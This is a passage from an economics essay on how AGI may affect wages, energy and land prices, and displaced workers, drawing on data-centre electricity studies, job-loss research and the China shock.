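Barnett's result depends on land staying fixed while everything else grows, whereas Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy too. If usable land grew tenfold in the example while labour and capital grew 100-fold, the wage would fall by 21% instead of 37%. If usable land also grew 100-fold, the wage wouldn't fall.

Faster invention would have a similar effect. If labour and capital grew 30% a year on fixed land, technology would have to improve by about 2.7% a year to keep wages steady. American TFP has grown by only about 1% a year since 2019, but AGI could speed that up by doing research as well as other work. Wages in the coming decades therefore depend on whether technology improves fast enough to offset scarcity, which can't be determined from Barnett's point about ultimate limits.

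Smith's argument for well-paid human work has a weakness, because only AI needs compute, but both AI and people need energy. If owners of AI could turn energy into compute cheaply, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food.

Smith doubts that this will happen soon. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making compute expensive. This is a good argument about the near term, but it is less reassuring about a world with AGI, which might learn to build chip factories cheaply and so remove the limit on compute that protects people.

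### Lower wages don't have to mean lower living standards

Restrepo argues that the total of wages and income from other scarce inputs can't fall, and this still applies if land stays fixed. In Barnett's model, the total of wages and income from land rises enormously.

The table applies the formula to four cases, with output before AGI set at 100. Smith favours limits on AI's use of resources, and the last two columns show possible versions. In one, a cap lets labour and capital grow only tenfold. In the other, the law keeps AI off half the land, and people work there with the capital they had before.

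| | Before AGI | AGI, no limits | Growth capped at tenfold | Half the land kept free of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 6,310 | 794 | 5,930 |
| People's wages | 60 | 38 | 48 | 56 |
| Income from land | 10 | 631 | 79 | 593 |
| Wages plus land | 70 | 669 | 127 | 649 |

Without limits, wages fall by 22 while income from land rises by 621, to 631. A tax of about 3.5% on income from land, shared equally, would replace the lost wages (0.035 × 631 ≈ 22), although people would still face much higher land prices. Someone who owns no land and receives no share of the tax is poorer. Barnett is broadly optimistic about living standards, because people could live on investments, government support or charity. He also warns that they could lose their property through expropriation or violence, and would then have no adequate wage to fall back on.

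The cap protects wages only partly and gives up 87% of the output. Keeping half the land free of AI preserves most of the wage and reduces output by about 6%, so a limit on land use may sacrifice far less output than a limit on AI itself. The law would also have to stop landowners from secretly using AI on the protected half. A tax on land leaves the most output to share, but people then depend on the government continuing to pay them.

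### Are data centres making electricity more expensive?

Today, people compete with AI most visibly for electricity. *Processing Power*, a Dallas Fed working paper by Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), uses an hour-by-hour model of American power markets. It estimates that by 2025 data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by 6.9% nationally and by 15.0% in northern Virginia. In the paper's preferred scenario, the national effect reaches 12.3% by 2028.

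About half of the extra money paid to generators is a transfer to power stations that would have run anyway and whose costs have not risen. This is a small example of Restrepo's point, because the owners of a scarce resource gain what its other users lose.

Household electricity bills don't have to rise with wholesale prices, because they also cover fixed costs, such as power lines, that can be spread over more sales. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and buys electricity for another 6 cents. If a data centre adds 20% to sales, the fixed cost falls to 5 cents per kWh. Even if the wholesale price rises to 6.5 cents, the total falls from 12 cents to 11.5.

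Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that this effect has dominated, and that the growth of data centres between 2019 and 2024 lowered rates for the average household customer by about 6%. An MIT paper instead estimated that data centres raised household prices by 2.1% between 2010 and 2024, with larger increases at investor-owned utilities, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

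The reduction is the less certain of these results. Companies may build data centres where power is already getting cheaper, so Watten and colleagues used the length of highway planned in each state in 1947 as an instrument for where data centres were built. Planned highway length predicts their location only weakly. Highways may also have affected power costs in other ways, for example by spreading out suburbs that need longer power lines. Watten and colleagues warn that their result could reverse if utilities can't add capacity fast enough.

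Even the estimates that show an increase in electricity prices are small so far. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania studied 42 utilities and attributed to new data centres about 4% of the rise in household prices between 2020 and 2025, and about 15% of the rise in industrial prices. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, calculates that a household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay an extra $1.70.

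Future increases could be larger. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled what would happen if, by 2030, developers built all 371 data centre projects announced in Texas. Household power would cost an extra 1.64 cents per kWh from May to October, about 9% of the current average American price. If developers could also build gas power stations beside the data centres, the increase would be only 0.92 cents. Energy is therefore more like ordinary capital than Barnett's fixed land, because its price depends heavily on how easily companies can add supply.

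Competition for energy is already visible in the 13 eastern and midwestern states served by PJM, a grid operator that holds auctions to pay power stations to be available in future years. The market's official monitor linked nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). In November, the monitor and state consumer advocates urged PJM to postpone its December auction, arguing that it could cost consumers billions unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

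How much households pay also depends on who covers the cost of new equipment. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) describes research that put the grid costs linked to data centre growth at $8.25 billion in 2025. Data centres paid 38% of that, and residents paid most of the rest. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share.

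### Land and construction

There is much less evidence on land. *Bidding Against Bezos*, a report by Food & Water Watch, a campaign group critical of data centres, estimates that running a 1-gigawatt data centre continuously on solar power would take nearly 20,000 acres. At that rate, the 38.9 gigawatts announced in Texas would need about 780,000 acres, or less than half a percent of the state. That could raise land prices near good grid connections, but it is far too little land to make food scarce.

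Competition for builders and equipment is more noticeable. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI is crowding out other investment. Businesses in several parts of the country report that they can't find construction workers, and investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

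Housebuilding has also declined in six of the last seven quarters. Baker attributes the latest fall to mortgage rates, which have risen by more than a percentage point in a year. Many analysts blame AI spending for most of the rise in long-term interest rates, but he isn't sure they are right. He also notes that deportations have reduced the supply of construction workers.

A shortage of builders makes homes more expensive, but it also gives builders more bargaining power over pay. Barnett's mechanism would weaken that power, because AGI could do the construction too. For now, data centres compete with households for electricity and materials, but they also increase demand for some kinds of human work.

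## How hard is it for displaced workers to move to other work?

In Ricardo's example, England gives up making wine and its winemakers make cloth instead. The theory of comparative advantage explains why this raises total output, but it doesn't cover how long the winemakers take to learn to weave, what they live on in the meantime, or whether the cloth makers hire younger people instead. Studies of past job losses suggest that workers' losses during such a move can be large and depend heavily on how many people have to move at once.

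### Gradual and sudden automation

In Restrepo's model, wages eventually depend on the cost of the compute that could replace people. How wages adjust along the way depends on whether firms are waiting for more compute or for better algorithms.

Suppose an accountant earns $50 an hour, and AI can do an hour of the accountant's work with 2 units of compute. While compute is scarce and costs $40 a unit, using AI for that hour would cost $80, so firms keep the accountant. They begin to use AI once the price falls to $25 a unit. After that, the wage falls with the price of compute. If compute settles at $15 a unit, the wage settles at $30 an hour.

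Now suppose compute already costs $15 a unit, but no AI can do the accountant's work. When a new model can do it, firms adopt it immediately and the wage drops from $50 to $30. The long-run wage is the same, but the accountant has no time to prepare.

When compute limits automation, firms automate each skill's tasks starting with those that need the least compute. Pay dips while people leave an automated task and can recover once they have moved to harder ones. Total wages across the economy rise steadily throughout. When algorithms limit automation, total wages can jump up or down with each advance. People whose work AI can't yet do may earn a large premium, which disappears when AI can do their last remaining task.

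Even the gradual path leaves out most of the difficulty of changing jobs. In the model, people switch freely between tasks that use the same skill but can never learn a different skill. The first assumption is reasonable for small changes, since most Danish chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. But an accountant who has to become a nurse needs years of training, which the model doesn't include.

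### Which path does late 2026 resemble?

Chips are scarce, and memory and computers have become more expensive. These rising prices are weak evidence for the sudden path, in which algorithms are the limit. In Restrepo's model, the value of compute falls steadily when compute is the limit, but it can jump when algorithms are the limit, because a new ability gives existing chips more valuable uses. The evidence is weak because chip factories take years to build, so prices would also rise if demand grew faster than expected.

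Firms' spending also suggests that the cost of compute is not the main obstacle to using AI in ordinary office work. The median American firm's AI budget per employee is a tiny fraction of a salary. If compute costs were holding firms back, we would expect AI to cost about as much as the staff it could replace. AI agents that run for days may cost that much, but using AI to draft a letter does not.

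AI models are also improving quickly. But firms have to reorganise work, check results and train staff to adopt each advance, whereas the economic model assumes they adopt it at once. This delay spreads the effects of a sudden change in what AI can do over several years. Late 2026 therefore looks most like the sudden path, slowed by adoption. Wages haven't dropped sharply so far, but slow adoption would protect them less if newer agents needed less reorganisation.

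### What people lose after a mass layoff

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, found that long-serving employees who left struggling firms earned about 25% less a year over the long term. The loss depended only slightly on age and sex, and more on the local labour market and the workers' former industry.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records to follow men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years at the same firm. They added up lost earnings over 20 years, giving less weight to later years. The average man lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his old pay if the national unemployment rate was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

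These figures don't apply to every job loss. American employers laid off about 7% of their workers each quarter between 1990 and 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think many, perhaps most, job losses cause little hardship. Their sample leaves out women, recent hires and people at small firms. The figures are most relevant to someone who has spent years building skills that one employer values.

Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied people in Washington State who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. Their earnings fell mainly because their hourly pay dropped and was slow to recover, and less because of long unemployment. Losing a job at a firm that paid all its workers well accounted for only 17% of the loss.

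An average can also misrepresent what usually happens. In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) studied people who lost their jobs when West German firms closed between 2000 and 2005. They compared each person with a weighted combination of similar people whose firms stayed open. The most common loss was only three months' pay over five years, and nearly a quarter of the displaced workers earned more than their comparison group.

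A minority with very large losses raised the average loss. For example, if eight people each lose three months' pay and two each lose four years' pay, the average loss is a year's pay. Some of the largest losses may not be real, because Hanushek and colleagues recorded zero earnings for people who became self-employed or took government jobs.

It is hard to predict which displaced workers will struggle. Age, education and other recorded characteristics explained less than 20% of the differences in losses, so a retraining programme aimed at, say, older workers would miss many of the people who need it most. Workers who recovered had usually changed industry, occupation or region soon after the closure, while the rest made about as many changes in the end, but later. Moving early may help, but people with good offers also find it easier to move early.

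Workers could find it harder to recover from AI than from their firm closing. An accountant whose firm fails can look for accounting work elsewhere, but if AI lowers the price of accounting, every employer will pay less for it.

### Lessons from the China shock

Trade with China tested comparative advantage on a large scale. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015. Economists had expected American factory workers to move to other industries and regions, which would have spread any losses thinly across the country.

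Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, compared local areas that competed heavily with Chinese imports with areas that competed less. They estimate that import competition reduced the share of people working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019. The overall employment rate fell by 86% of that amount, so jobs in other industries made up for very little of the loss. Competition from China stopped intensifying around 2010, but the job losses persisted through 2019.

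Few people left the affected areas. Only immigrants and American-born adults aged 25 to 39 moved away in noticeable numbers. Government benefits replaced little of the lost income. Areas with few graduates and a narrow range of industries did worst.

A later paper, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), used records that follow individual workers. The table shows the effect by 2019 of one standard deviation more import competition. The top row is a percentage of the area's working-age population in 2000, and the bottom row is a percentage of its manufacturing workers that year.

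| | Local manufacturing | Other local work | Work elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the area | −1.4 | +3.5 | – | +2.1 |
| People in manufacturing in 2000 | −1.2 | +2.5 | −1.6 | −0.3 |

The affected areas more than replaced the jobs they had lost, though it took over a decade. Their populations grew too, so a smaller share of people had jobs than in other areas, although that difference could be due to chance. Most of the new jobs were in lower-paying services such as schools, shops, restaurants and health care, and they went largely to young people starting their careers and to immigrants. Former factory workers filled only about a tenth of them.

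By 2019, people who had worked in manufacturing in more affected areas in 2000 were almost as likely to have a job as similar people in less affected areas. But those who started with low or middling pay were less likely to have reached the top third of earners. They had also become less likely to work in another area, the opposite of what economists expected.

These estimates compare areas within the country, so they don't show that trade made the country as a whole poorer. Autor and colleagues cite models in which the United States gained slightly overall. Comparative advantage was therefore a reasonable guide to total output, but it didn't predict well what happened to the people who had to find other work.

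Job losses from AI may be spread more evenly than those from Chinese imports, because exposed office work is common in large cities with many graduates and many kinds of employer. But workers displaced by Chinese imports could find work in hospitals and schools, which the imports didn't compete with. AI could reduce demand for a displaced worker's old occupation and for several of the obvious alternatives at the same time.

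### Where do call centre workers go?

Call centres offer an early look at how displaced workers move to other work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls in any earlier quarter since at least 2009. The decline began in rich countries.

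In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to grow in step with other white-collar employment. Since ChatGPT's release, it has stalled or fallen while the rest has kept growing. AI is a plausible cause, since a general slowdown would probably have affected other white-collar jobs too.

Most former call centre workers don't move into the growing occupations. Among those who move on in these countries, only 10.8% go into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half take other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Many of these jobs are also exposed to AI, so some people may have to move again. But the figures cover everyone who moved, including people who would have left without AI.

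The Philippines is a counterexample. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the country's contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employ 1.68 million. The wider outsourcing industry has lowered its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but the old target required growth of about 9.6% a year, so it may simply have been too ambitious.

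AI may be helping Philippine call centres win work from richer countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when AI removes language barriers. As a precedent, Fortune cites research finding that an early AI translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. If employers are moving work abroad as well as automating it, call centre employment can fall worldwide while growing in the Philippines. That growth doesn't help someone who has lost a call centre job in Ohio, or show how many more Filipinos the industry would have hired without AI.

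### How much change can an economy absorb?

In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson argues that the risk of mass unemployment depends partly on how fast AI raises productivity. Earlier general purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two, and the economy easily absorbed the effects on total employment. Some enthusiasts predict that AI will add 5 to 10 points to annual growth for a few years, an increase no whole economy has ever had. If that happened, workers might not be able to move to other work fast enough.

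The United States has about 160 million payroll jobs. If output didn't respond, an extra 1.5% of productivity growth would free the equivalent of 2.4 million workers a year. An extra 5% would free 8 million, and an extra 10% would free 16 million. Lower prices and new products would create work for many of them, but building new businesses and training people takes time.

Retirement makes slow change much easier. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of an occupation's workers retire each year. The occupation can then shrink by 2% a year without layoffs, as long as employers hire fewer people. If it shrinks by 10% a year, about 7.5% of its workers have to leave before retirement each year, even if employers hire nobody. In areas that competed with China, most of the long-term fall in manufacturing employment came from fewer young people entering manufacturing.

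Faster change also costs each displaced worker more. Davis and von Wachter's estimates imply that people lose about twice as much when they look for work in a weak labour market. If twice as many people lose their jobs and each loses twice as much, the total cost is four times as high.

Whatever the cause, American productivity growth has risen by only about 0.7 points so far, well within the range that Syverson says the economy has absorbed before. But his point is about total employment. The China shock was too small to cause mass unemployment nationwide, yet it left some areas worse off for two decades.

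### Who will train the next experts?

Cutting recruitment spares existing staff, but it shifts the harm to young people, whose employment in exposed American occupations has fallen 19% behind that of their peers. It may also leave employers short of experienced workers later.

Suppose an occupation takes on 100 recruits a year, who need five years to become experienced and then work for another 30. It has 3,000 experienced workers. If employers cut recruitment to 80 a year, that number stays the same for five years and then falls by 20 a year, reaching 2,800 by 15 years after the cut. If employers then notice the shortage and return to 100 recruits a year, the number keeps falling for another five years, because the new recruits are still learning.

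Individual firms have little reason to prevent this. The simple work that junior staff do has traditionally covered much of the cost of training them. Suppose a trainee costs $60,000 a year and does simple work worth $55,000, so that training a future expert costs the firm a net $5,000 a year. If AI cuts the value of that work to $20,000, the net cost rises to $40,000, and a competitor can still hire the trainee away afterwards. Every firm may then prefer to recruit experienced people that other firms have trained.

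The Straits Times article, by the economist JC Punongbayan, recommends paid apprenticeships and supervision as workers move into harder work. It also suggests judging publicly funded training by whether people find jobs, keep them and earn more. Governments could share the cost of apprenticeships, since other employers benefit from the skills too.

AI might also shorten the training. Novice customer support agents gained far more from AI than experienced ones, and if they keep what they learn, they could become experts sooner. If recruits in the example needed three years instead of five, employers could respond to a shortage two years sooner. If AI became able to do the experienced workers' jobs before they retired, there would be no shortage, but those workers would then need new jobs as well.
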